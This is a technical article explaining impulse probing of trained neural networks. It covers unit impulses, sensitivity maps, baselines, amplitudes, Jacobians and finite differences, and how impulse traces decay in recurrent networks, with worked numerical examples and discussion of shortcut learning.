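# Impulse probing of trained neural networks: testing learned input dependencies with single-input signals

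## Impulses, responses and what a trained network is supposed to have learned

Impulse probing tests which inputs a trained neural network depends on. The tester gives the network an input that is neutral everywhere except at one position, and records how the outputs and the values inside the network change. Repeating this at every position produces a table of sensitivities, which the tester can compare with the dependencies the designers meant the network to learn. Impulses are a standard tool of signal processing, the branch of engineering concerned with sound, images and other measured signals. Econometricians use a similar method to trace how a shock spreads through a group of economic time series.

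A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match a collection of examples. Researchers then measure accuracy on the test set, a part of the same collection held back from training. This procedure does not determine which inputs the network relies on. If two inputs rise and fall together in the examples, a network can reach the same accuracy with either of them, and the difference shows only on data where the two inputs vary separately.

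### Accurate for the wrong reason

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the objects appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test pictures with the same arrangement cannot show which rule the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it scores well on such tests but fails under changed conditions.

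Real datasets contain shortcuts too. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of real and fake news articles in which all the real articles came from one newswire and the fake ones from other outlets. A classifier given only each article's subject label reached a perfect F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1). DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model given the text, scored 0.9993 on held-back articles. When Verma applied the models to LIAR, a separately built set of fact-checked claims, their ranking of true and false claims was close to chance. The change of format may explain some of that drop, since LIAR consists of short claims and the training texts were whole articles, but it can't explain the perfect score from subject labels alone. Verma also found that the dependence was spread across many words, since a simple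 linear classifier still scored 0.926 after he deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted single words.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that held-back test data often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data, so high test accuracy does not show that a network has avoided relying on them. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that two image classifiers both did well on the same task while depending on quite different spurious patterns.

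The weakness lies in the scores as much as in the networks. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple water-accounting models, neither of them a network, to the same daily record of river flow. One model conserved water. The other sent 15% of its water input to a sink that was missing from its outputs. The models scored 0.97 and 0.93 on the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, the usual score for river-flow models, where 1 is a perfect fit. A widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good.

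To find errors of this kind, a tester needs a statement of the intended behaviour: which inputs should matter, with what sign, after what delay and by how much. The statement must come from a source other than the network, such as the physics of a river basin or the specification of a filter. Writing it involves a choice, because the training data may not determine which behaviour is intended. Geirhos and colleagues note that people normally sort stars and moons by shape, but the training pictures alone do not favour shape over location.

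### Positions, baselines and the Kronecker delta

A network takes a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), as input. An input position is one place in that list. It might hold the brightness of one pixel in an image, or one day's rainfall in a river model. The network computes further numbers, its hidden state, between input and output. The baseline, x₀, is the reference input that the tester disturbs, often all zeros or the average of the training data.

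The Kronecker delta, δᵢⱼ, equals 1 when the indices i and j are the same and 0 when they differ. Fixing j and letting i run through all positions gives the unit impulse eⱼ, a list with a 1 at position j and zeros everywhere else. With three inputs, e₂ = (0, 1, 0). Signal processing uses a one-index version for sequences, δ[n], which is 1 at n = 0 and 0 at every other step. Continuous signals require the Dirac delta, which has a meaning only inside an integral, as the appendix *Impulses, samples, and delta's, Oh My!* explains. Impulse probing needs only the Kronecker delta because networks work on discrete lists.

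To probe position j, the tester adds an impulse of amplitude a to the baseline and subtracts the undisturbed output:

response = f(x₀ + a·eⱼ) − f(x₀)

The subtraction matters because most networks produce some output even for a neutral input. The same formula applies to a hidden state if f stands for the hidden values instead of the output. A sensitivity map collects the responses, with one column for each input position and one row for each output or hidden unit.

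### Why one impulse describes a linear filter completely

For one class of systems, the response to a single impulse determines the response to any input. MIT's lecture *Unit-Sample Response and Convolution* (2026) defines this class by three properties. A system is additive if its response to a sum of signals equals the sum of its responses to each signal alone. It is homogeneous if multiplying the input by a constant multiplies the output by the same constant. A system with both properties is linear. It is shift-invariant (or time-invariant, if the positions are moments in time) if delaying the input delays the output by the same amount and changes nothing else.

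Now feed such a system the unit impulse δ[n] and call the result h[n], the impulse response. Shift invariance gives the response to an impulse at any other step m: it is h[n − m], the same shape moved along. Homogeneity gives the response to an impulse of any size. The textbook chapter *The Delta Function and Impulse Response* has the example of a signal that is −3 at sample 8 and zero elsewhere, for which the output must be −3h[n − 8]. Any signal x is a sum of such scaled and shifted impulses, one per sample, and by additivity its output is the sum of their responses:

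y[n] = Σₘ x[m]·h[n − m]

Breaking the input into parts and adding up the responses is called superposition, and the sum is a convolution. Anyone who knows the impulse response h can compute the output for any input without testing the system again.

A three-tap filter shows this in numbers. Its output is a weighted sum of the current input and the two before it:

y[n] = 0.5·x[n] + 0.3·x[n − 1] + 0.2·x[n − 2]

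An impulse of size 1 at step 0 produces 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.2, then zeros, so the impulse response is the list of weights. For the signal 2, 1, 3, with zeros before and after, each sample contributes a scaled and delayed copy of this response, and the output at each step is the sum of the copies at that step.

| Contribution | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
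| From the 2 at step 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| From the 1 at step 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| From the 3 at step 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Output | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The filter's own formula gives the same result. At step 2, for instance, it yields 0.5·3 + 0.3·1 + 0.2·2 = 2.2.

The filter also shows how an impulse can reveal an error that an accuracy score misses. Suppose a network trained to imitate the filter has only learned to copy the current input, which amounts to weights of 1, 0 and 0. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the two outputs are identical when a signal has held steady for three steps and nearly identical when it changes slowly. The network would therefore score well on a test set of slow signals. An impulse distinguishes the two immediately, because the filter returns 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and the network returns 1, 0, 0.

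### What a neural network adds

Most networks owe their flexibility to simple nonlinear functions placed between linear steps. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z): it passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The following network has three inputs and two ReLUs, and is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + x₂ + 3·max(0, x₁ + x₃ − 1)

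Suppose a network's designers wanted it to learn the rule y = x₁ + x₂ and ignore x₃. If the rule it learned were written as a formula, any dependence on x₃ would be visible, but nobody can read that dependence off a network with millions of weights.

The guarantees of the linear case mostly fail here. Homogeneity fails because, from an all-zero baseline, an impulse of amplitude 1 at x₁ raises the output by 1, while an impulse of amplitude 2 raises it by 6. Additivity fails because x₁ and x₃ can jointly push the second ReLU above zero when neither does so alone. Any network that gives each position its own weights also loses shift invariance. The response also depends on the baseline and, in a sequence, on earlier inputs. In *Identification of Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear Dynamic Models*, Gouriéroux and Lee (2025) define the response of a time series as the difference between a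 disturbed path and an undisturbed one. They point out that in a linear model this difference is proportional to the shock and independent of the series' history, but that neither property holds in general in nonlinear models. *A Deep Learning Approach to Analyzing Continuous-Time Systems* (2022) likewise warns that the response to one impulse may depend on the nature and timing of earlier ones. In *The Filter Echo*, Gaa, Weickert and colleagues (2025) show that the output of many adaptive image filters is still a weighted sum of impulse responses, but the responses differ from pixel to pixel and change with the image. In a nonlinear network, each measured response is exact for the baseline and amplitude that produced it, but cannot be assumed to hold for others.

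The Jacobian describes the response to very small disturbances more simply. It is the table of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input, taken at a given input. Column j gives the rate at which each output changes under an infinitesimal impulse at position j. At (0, 0, 0), both ReLUs in the example are off and the Jacobian is (0, 1, 0). At (1, 0, 1), both are on and it is (5, 1, 3). As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so the Jacobian exactly predicts the response to an impulse too small to switch any ReLU. In *The Neural Echo*, Wang, Gaa and colleagues (2026) use this to extend impulse responses from classical filters to differentiable networks, where the columns of the Jacobian are the impulse responses around the given input.

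Networks for sequences need a memory. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a hidden state h from step to step, typically by a rule such as

hₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b)

where W, U and b hold trained weights and tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. (The letter h is traditional both for a hidden state and for an impulse response.) An impulse at one step can thus affect every later output, though never an earlier one. Because the weights are the same at every step, such a network can keep shift invariance even though it is nonlinear. If it starts in a state that the baseline input leaves unchanged, delaying the impulse only delays the response.

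In a plain recurrent network the trace of an early input often fades quickly. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a separate memory cell c and controls it with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from the current input and the previous hidden state:

cₜ = Fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ  and  hₜ = oₜ·tanh(cₜ)

The multiplications are done entry by entry. The forget gate F sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i how much of the new content g enters, and the output gate o how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. With F close to 1, the effect of an impulse can last for hundreds of steps. An impulse can also change the gates, which affects what happens to the memory already in the cell. Hydrologists use LSTMs widely, and Li and colleagues say they predict river flow with high skill when trained on many river basins at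 once.

### Response, use and cause

The statement "the network depends on this input" can mean that changing the input changes the output, or that the input accounts for differences among the network's predictions on real data. A reader may also take it to mean that the quantity the input represents causes the outcome in the world. These three claims need different evidence.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a case that shows how response, use and cause differ. A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on each hospital's rate of pneumonia. Changing the token's pixels and observing the output would show that the network responds to the token. Whether the network uses the token depends on the scans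 it receives. If every scan carried the same token, the network would respond to it as before, but the token would explain none of the differences in output between patients. The token does not cause pneumonia, even if the network responds to it and uses it.

Impulse probing measures how the output responds to an input, which can differ from how the two are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a simple example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and let the two inputs always be equal in the data. An impulse at x₂ doesn't change the output at any baseline. Yet x₂ predicts the output perfectly in the data, and some attribution methods, which score each feature's contribution to a single prediction, give it a nonzero score. The impulse shows that f does not depend on x₂, but it does so by making x₂ differ from x₁, which never happens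 in the data. This is harmless for the two-input function, but for a trained network it means testing behaviour that training never shaped.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same split in health data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. One way of computing attributions still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with the inputs the model does use. They argue that the right attribution depends on its purpose. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responds to, while a biologist looking for genes that matter may prefer credit to spread across correlated measurements. An impulse response addresses the loan applicant's question, because it measures what the model responds to.

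Probing a network shows what causes its output, which may differ from what causes the outcome in the world. Janzing and colleagues separate the true features of an object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output, but only inside the computer, even where the real relation runs the other way, as when a network predicts a disease from a symptom that the disease produces. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) observes that researchers generally know their analyses describe only the model, but still often imply that the effects they find extend to the real phenomenon. If a neural network that models a river responds to rain after two days, a tester can check that delay against the intended behaviour, but hydrologists would have to measure whether water in the basin really takes two days to reach the gauge.

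## How to build the probe and compute a sensitivity map

To make a sensitivity map, a tester needs to be able to run the network on inputs of their own choosing and to know the typical range of each input. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the weights and switch the network to inference mode, the setting for making predictions.
2. Choose a baseline x₀ and an amplitude a.
3. Run the network on x₀ and store the output f(x₀).
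4. For each position j from 1 to N, run the network on x₀ + a·eⱼ, subtract f(x₀), and store the difference as column j of the map.

If the network has several outputs f₁, f₂ and so on, the entry in row i and column j is

Sᵢⱼ = fᵢ(x₀ + a·eⱼ) − fᵢ(x₀)

The map takes N + 1 forward passes (runs of the network from input to output), one for the baseline and one for each of the N positions. More outputs do not require more passes, because each pass produces all the outputs, as well as the hidden values if the tester stores them. A river model that reads five weather variables for each of 365 days has 1,825 positions and needs 1,826 passes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel and needs 150,529 passes. No pass depends on the result of another, so a computer can run many in a batch.

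Sathish and Sheet (2019), in *Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy*, applied an impulse to LeNet-5, a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They recorded the responses of its convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. They repeated this with a version that had ten times as many weights in each layer. More of the filters in the larger network gave nearly identical responses, which they took as a sign of redundancy.

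### Keeping the passes comparable

The subtraction isolates the effect of the impulse only if nothing else changes between passes. Dropout and batch normalisation break this condition in training mode, which is why the first step uses inference mode. Dropout switches off a random selection of hidden units on each pass, so two runs on the same input give different outputs. Batch normalisation rescales hidden values by their mean and variance across the current batch, so if the tester runs all N + 1 inputs as one batch, each output depends partly on the other inputs.

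In *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Mikulski and Uhl (2026) show that batch normalisation also corrupts derivatives without any warning. A standard shortcut for computing derivatives over a batch returns the sum of an input's effects on every output in the batch, rather than only its effect on its own output. For batch normalisation, they remove the problem by using fixed averages gathered during training, as inference mode does. In recurrent networks, every pass must also start from the same hidden state, or traces of one impulse will carry over into the next.

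The baseline output needs to be subtracted because networks have biases, which are constants that layers add to their weighted sums. For example, the function f(x) = 0.5·x₁ + 3 does not depend on its second input. From a zero baseline, unit impulses at the two positions produce outputs of 3.5 and 3, so without the subtraction the second input would appear to matter almost as much as the first. Subtracting the baseline output of 3 gives responses of 0.5 and 0. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that a zero input always gives a zero output if all biases are zero and every nonlinear function passes through the origin. In practice the output is often near zero even when these conditions don't hold, but measuring it requires only one forward pass.

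### The first map of the example network

The example network from the previous section is

f(x) = 2·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + x₂ + 3·max(0, x₁ + x₃ − 1)

A baseline of zero and an amplitude of 1 require four passes.

| Input | First ReLU term | x₂ | Second ReLU term | Output | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 · 0.5 = 1 | 0 | 3 · 0 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
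| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 · 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sensitivity map is (1, 1, 0). Unit impulses applied to the intended rule, y = x₁ + x₂, give the same map, so the network matches the rule exactly at this baseline and amplitude.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline represents the absence of a signal, but most networks can't leave out an input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods* explains that removing a feature would require retraining, so testers simulate its absence with a fixed value, usually zero. That value is also a legitimate input, so a zero in an image can mean either "no information" or a black pixel.

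Zero and the training mean are the same baseline if the network takes standardised inputs. To standardise an input, engineers subtract its training mean and divide by its standard deviation:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The result is zero exactly when x equals the mean. For a network that takes raw values, or values scaled from 0 to 1, the two baselines differ, so the tester has to choose between them.

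The mean is also a flawed baseline because it may not resemble any real input. Suppose daily rainfall at a site averages 3 mm, with a standard deviation of 8 mm. A baseline of zero in standardised units then describes 3 mm of rain every day, which no climate produces. A dry spell would be −0.375 every day. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes the same point about images, noting that the average picture in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is a uniform grey.

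Most evidence on which baseline works best comes from attribution methods, many of which also compare an input with a reference. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons, including one in which a zero baseline gave poor and unreliable results while a mean image or the mean of each colour channel did better. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) tested common baselines on tabular data and found that the choice can dramatically affect how well attributions discriminate between features. Neither result shows which baseline is best for impulse maps. If the intended behaviour includes a natural resting state, such as silence for an audio filter or a dry basin for a river model, that state is a reasonable baseline because the intended response to an impulse is easiest to define there.

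### Amplitude, units and sign

An amplitude of 1 means different things for different inputs unless they share a scale. One millimetre of rain is a small change, while one unit of a variable that runs from 0 to 1 is the largest change possible. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), who describe their sensitivity analysis software in *NeuralSens*, warn that derivatives can mislead for the same reason if the inputs have not been normalised. Measuring the amplitude in standard deviations solves most of this problem. For standardised inputs, a = 1 is already one standard deviation. For raw inputs, the tester sets the amplitude at each position to that input's standard deviation.

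The choice of units can reverse the ranking of two inputs. Suppose a river model's output rises by 0.5 for each extra millimetre of rain and by 0.6 for each extra degree of temperature. Temperature has the larger effect per unit. But if rain has a standard deviation of 8 mm and temperature one of 6 °C, a change of one standard deviation moves the output by 4.0 for rain and 3.6 for temperature, so rain has the larger effect.

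Dividing each response by the amplitude a gives a response per unit of input. For a linear network this quotient doesn't depend on a, but for a nonlinear network it can, so a map should always be labelled with its amplitude. Dividing by amplitudes in raw units also brings back the problem of mixed scales, because some columns would be in output per millimetre and others in output per degree.

A negative impulse, x₀ − a·eⱼ, can reveal behavior that a positive one misses if the network is nonlinear. In a linear network, it only reverses the sign of the response. With a baseline of zero, a single ReLU returns 1 for an impulse of +1 and 0 for −1, while f(x) = x² returns 1 for both. A tester who wants both signs needs 2N + 1 passes and should store the two maps separately, because averaging them can hide these differences.

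Some negative impulses correspond to impossible inputs. In the rainfall example, one standard deviation below the mean is −5 mm of rain, which cannot have appeared in the training data.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline* observes that analysts often keep only the absolute size of an attribution. They then cannot tell whether an increase in the input pushes the output up or down. The sign is essential in an impulse map because the intended behaviour usually specifies it.

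### Small impulses and the Jacobian

For a smooth network, the link between impulse responses and derivatives follows from a Taylor expansion, which writes the output near the baseline as a series in powers of a:

fᵢ(x₀ + a·eⱼ) = fᵢ(x₀) + a·Jᵢⱼ + (a²/2)·Hᵢⱼ + …

Here Jᵢⱼ is the Jacobian entry for output i and input j, and Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of that output with respect to the same input. Subtracting fᵢ(x₀) and dividing by a gives

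Sᵢⱼ / a = Jᵢⱼ + (a/2)·Hᵢⱼ + …

As a shrinks, column j of the map divided by a approaches column j of the Jacobian, because every term after the first goes to zero. For f(x) = x² at a baseline of 1, where the derivative is 2, amplitudes of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give quotients of 3, 2.1 and 2.01.

Numerical analysts call this quotient a forward difference. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) sets it beside the central difference, which uses impulses of both signs:

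(f(x₀ + a·eⱼ) − f(x₀ − a·eⱼ)) / 2a

The terms in Hᵢⱼ cancel, so the error shrinks with a² instead of a. For x² at a baseline of 1 and an amplitude of 1, the central difference is (4 − 0)/2 = 2, which is the exact derivative. At a baseline of 0 it is 0, which is also exact, even though an impulse of either sign raises the output by 1.

The amplitude a cannot be arbitrarily small, because computers store numbers to limited precision. With a tiny impulse, the two outputs agree in nearly all their digits, so their difference is mostly rounding error, which dividing by a magnifies. Mikulski and Uhl model the total error of a central difference as the sum of a term that grows with a² and a term proportional to ε/a, where ε is the gap between 1 and the next number the format can store. The error is smallest at an amplitude proportional to the cube root of ε, which is about 0.005 in ordinary 32-bit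 arithmetic. In BF16, a 16-bit format that many large networks use to save memory, Mikulski and Uhl measured the best step at about 0.3. This was comparable to the whole range of the inputs in their problem, and they concluded that the format was unusable for their purpose.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) reported a more favourable result for BF16, finding a range of step sizes at which finite differences approximated derivatives well in the language model GPT2-Large. However, the experiment perturbed the model's weights instead of its inputs and compared only the directions of the resulting vectors, which is a less demanding test than comparing each value. The paper recommends choosing the step size on the exact model being studied. An impulse of one standard deviation is normally large enough to keep rounding error small, but rounding can still be a problem if the baseline is far from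 zero. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.1 to a baseline of 100 leaves it at 100, and the network never receives the impulse.

A tester who wants derivatives can usually use automatic differentiation instead of small impulses. This method, which is built into modern machine-learning software, applies the chain rule to each operation in the network and needs no step size. Its forward mode yields one column of the Jacobian per pass, so it takes about as much computation as an impulse map. In reverse mode, a single pass yields one row, which contains the derivatives of one output with respect to every input, such as the score for a chosen class with respect to all 150,528 inputs of an image classifier.

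A finite impulse is the better choice if the network is flat around the baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that a feature can have a gradient near zero and still change a prediction substantially. The example network's Jacobian at the all-zero baseline is (0, 1, 0), so it doesn't show the dependence on x₁. The impulse of amplitude 1 does, because it crosses the first ReLU's threshold of 0.5. ReLU networks without biases are an extreme case. With an all-zero baseline, every ReLU receives exactly 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Software such as NeuralSens commonly uses a slope of 0 there, so the derivative along any path through a ReLU is zero, however strongly the network depends on its inputs.

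Finite impulses also work on networks that the tester can run but not inspect. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) lists differentiating such black boxes, provided they have few inputs, as one of the main uses of finite differences. Finite impulses are also useful when the intended behaviour concerns changes of realistic size. For example, a hydrologist can estimate how a river should respond to 20 mm of rain more easily than how it should respond to an infinitesimal amount.

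### Binary inputs and tokens

An input that is either off or on has no small changes, so the natural impulse is the step from 0 to 1. Herrera Paredes, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Design of synthetic bacterial communities for predictable plant phenotypes*, trained a network to predict the phosphate content of plant shoots from twelve binary inputs. Nine of these recorded whether a particular group of bacteria was present. The team measured the sensitivity to input i as the output with that input on minus the output with it off, keeping the others fixed:

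ρᵢ(x) = f(x with xᵢ = 1) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)

In a linear model, this difference is the weight wᵢ, whatever the other inputs are. In a linear model with added terms for pairs of inputs, it is wᵢ + Σⱼ θᵢⱼ·xⱼ, where θᵢⱼ is the weight of the pair, so the sensitivity depends on which other inputs are on. The team had no simple formula for the neural network, so they computed the differences numerically, using communities of two bacterial groups, like those in the training data, instead of starting from an input with everything off. The strongest effects were broadly the same in all three models and came from the phosphate level of the growth medium and the groups of harmful bacteria, but the network's sensitivities varied more across contexts.

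The usual baseline of 0 and impulse of 1 can mislead a tester when a binary input has been standardised. For example, a feature that is on in 10% of the training examples has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so standardising codes off as −0.33 and on as 3. The input never takes the values 0 or 1 in training. The tester should set it to its actual codes for off and on instead.

Categorical inputs with more than two values have no natural zero or unit. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* gives the example of a nominal feature (one whose values are only labels) coded 0, 1, 2 and 3, where a zero baseline makes the attributions meaningless. Category 0 is no more neutral than category 3, and adding 1 to a code switches to an unrelated category. Language models have this problem at every position because they read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with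 an arbitrary number.

When the input is a sequence of tokens, the tester can replace one token with another instead of adding a number. The baseline is then also a sequence of tokens, perhaps filled with a padding symbol if the model has one, and the response is the change in output after one replacement. The response depends on both the original token and its replacement, as well as on the position. A DNA sequence of 20 letters allows three replacements at each position, so a complete map takes 61 passes, including one for the baseline. A language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would need that many passes per position, so the tester has to select a few replacements. The tester can also disturb the embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts each token. Embeddings allow small additions, but the disturbed list will seldom correspond to any real token.

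### Averaging over many baselines

A single map describes the network around one baseline. To summarise its behaviour more widely, the tester can repeat the measurement at many baselines and average the results. NeuralSens does this with derivatives, using each row of a dataset as a baseline. If sₙ is the derivative of one output with respect to one input at row n, and there are M rows, the package reports three numbers for each input:

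- the mean sensitivity, (1/M)·Σ sₙ
- the standard deviation of the sₙ
- the mean squared sensitivity, √((1/M)·Σ sₙ²), which despite its name includes a square root

The same formulas work for finite impulse responses divided by the amplitude.

Pizarroso and colleagues give rules for reading these numbers. A mean and standard deviation both near zero indicate that the network ignores the input. A clearly nonzero mean with a standard deviation near zero indicates a linear effect, and a large standard deviation indicates a nonlinear one. They tested the rules on simulated data generated by Y = X₁² − 0.5·X₂ plus a little noise, with a third input X₃ that had no effect. All three inputs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the rule itself, leaving out the noise, the exact values are:

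| Input | Mean sensitivity | Standard deviation | Mean squared sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| X₂ | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained network's derivatives were close to the expected values on average. For X₃, the derivative had a mean of −0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.030. Individual points were less exact. In the first two rows of the data, the derivative for X₂ was −0.45 and −0.35 instead of −0.5. Pizarroso and colleagues give no firm threshold for how small a standard deviation must be to count as zero.

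The row for X₁ shows why the mean alone is not enough: positive and negative slopes cancel, so an input with a strong effect can have a mean of zero. The same can happen with real data. In a network that Pizarroso and colleagues trained on daily electricity demand in Madrid, the sensitivity to temperature was positive in summer, when warmer days mean more air conditioning, and negative in winter, when they mean less heating. The mean squared sensitivity avoids the cancellation but loses the sign.

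Averaging finite responses over baselines is an established technique in the sensitivity analysis of computer simulations. In *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) describe a method that Morris published in 1991. It picks R random baselines, changes one input at a time by a large step, and divides the change in output by the step. The result, which Morris called an elementary effect, is an impulse response divided by the impulse's amplitude. For N inputs, the method takes N + 1 runs per baseline, or R·(N + 1) in total. A large standard deviation among an input's elementary effects can mean that its own effect is nonlinear or that it interacts with other inputs. Interactions also limit the NeuralSens rules. For example, the function x₁·x₂ is linear in x₁ for any fixed x₂, but its slope with respect to x₁ varies from row to row.

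Later work added the mean of the absolute effects, so that positive and negative effects cannot cancel. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) describes a common way to display the results, a scatter plot of the standard deviation against this absolute mean. Kucherenko and Iooss criticise the method's large steps because they can miss effects on a much finer scale. If the output rises and falls again within one step, the measured effect may be zero. They prefer to average squared derivatives. Reverse-mode differentiation can compute these derivatives for all inputs with no more than four to six times the computation of one run.

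An average over baselines can also hide an input that matters only in rare conditions. Suppose the derivative for one input is 10 at one baseline in a hundred and 0 at the rest, while another input has a derivative of 1 everywhere. Their mean absolute sensitivities are 0.1 and 1. Their mean squared sensitivities are both 1, so that measure cannot tell the two apart. The largest values are 10 and 1. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, therefore compute a whole family of averages:

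M_α = ((1/M)·Σ |sₙ|^α)^(1/α)

This is the mean absolute sensitivity when α = 1 and the mean squared sensitivity when α = 2. As α grows, the largest derivatives get more weight and the average approaches the maximum. A plot of sensitivity against α is flat at 1 for the second input and rises from 0.1 towards 10 for the first.

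## Following an impulse through hidden states

An impulse can change values inside a network without changing its output. This happens with x₃ in the example network, f(x) = 2·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + x₂ + 3·max(0, x₁ + x₃ − 1). From an all-zero baseline, a unit impulse at x₃ raises the sum inside the second ReLU from −1 to 0. The ReLU still returns 0, so the sensitivity map has a zero for x₃. A tester who also records the sum gets a response of 1, which shows that x₃ enters the network and could affect the output if x₁ were higher. In a recurrent network, a change in the hidden state can last for many steps before it affects the output, or fade without affecting it.

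### The response as a product of Jacobians

A recurrent network updates its hidden state by a rule of the form hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). Suppose the tester adds a small impulse of amplitude a to input j at step s, and let δhₜ be the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed states at step t. At step s,

δhₛ ≈ a·Bₛ·eⱼ

where Bₛ, the input Jacobian, holds the derivatives of the new state with respect to the current input. After step s the two runs receive identical inputs, so the difference can only travel through the state:

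δhₜ ≈ Aₜ·δhₜ₋₁

Here Aₜ, the recurrent Jacobian, holds the derivatives of the new state with respect to the previous one. Applying this rule at every step from s + 1 to t gives

δhₜ ≈ a·Aₜ·Aₜ₋₁·…·Aₛ₊₁·Bₛ·eⱼ

If the network computes its output as yₜ = C·hₜ, the output changes by C·δhₜ. For the tanh network hₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b), Aₜ is U with each row i multiplied by 1 − hₜ,ᵢ², where hₜ,ᵢ is the value of unit i at time t in the undisturbed run. Lim (2020), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory*, derives a fuller version, written as a series, for noisy networks in continuous time. Its first term contains the effect of a small impulse at time s on the output at time t, and later terms contain the joint effects of inputs at two or more times.

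With a single hidden value and the rule hₜ = 0.9·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, every A is 0.9 and B is 1. A unit impulse leaves a trace of 0.9ᵏ after k steps. The trace halves in ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 steps, and about 12% remains after 20. Because the rule is linear, the fraction remaining is the same for any amplitude and any baseline.

Applying tanh to the right-hand side gives hₜ = tanh(0.9·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), which behaves differently. Each run starts from h = 0, and the table shows the trace from the impulse step onward.

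| Rule and impulse | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, impulse of 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| tanh, impulse of 1 | 0.762 | 0.595 | 0.490 | 0.414 | 0.310 |
| tanh, impulse of 3 | 0.995 | 0.714 | 0.567 | 0.470 | 0.345 |

After one further step, impulses of 1 and 3 leave traces of about 0.595 and 0.714, so tripling the impulse increases the trace by only a fifth. The linearised formula predicts 0.9 and 2.7. The larger impulse's trace also falls to half its initial value sooner, between steps 2 and 3 instead of between steps 3 and 4. The halving time approaches 6.6 steps only for very small impulses.

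Memory also depends on the baseline. If the input stays at 1, the tanh unit settles at about 0.952, where A is 0.9·(1 − 0.952²) ≈ 0.084, so a small impulse loses more than 90% of its trace at every step. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies* (2021) raises the related objection that the usual theory of memory in these networks assumes no input arrives after the impulse. It proposes measuring memory by the Jacobian of the state, which accounts for later inputs.

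A network with many hidden units may have many decay times. Near a resting state, A is the same at every step, and each of its eigenvalues λ is the factor by which one pattern of hidden values grows or shrinks per step. A shrinking pattern falls to 1/e of its size, about 37%, in −1/ln|λ| steps. *State of Mind* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports these times for a linear model that predicts brain scans of people watching films. The model's state has 2,048 dimensions and advances in steps of 1.49 seconds. All the eigenvalues were below 1 in size. The largest, 0.9951, gives a decay time of about five minutes, and 21.7% of the patterns had decay times longer than 30 seconds.

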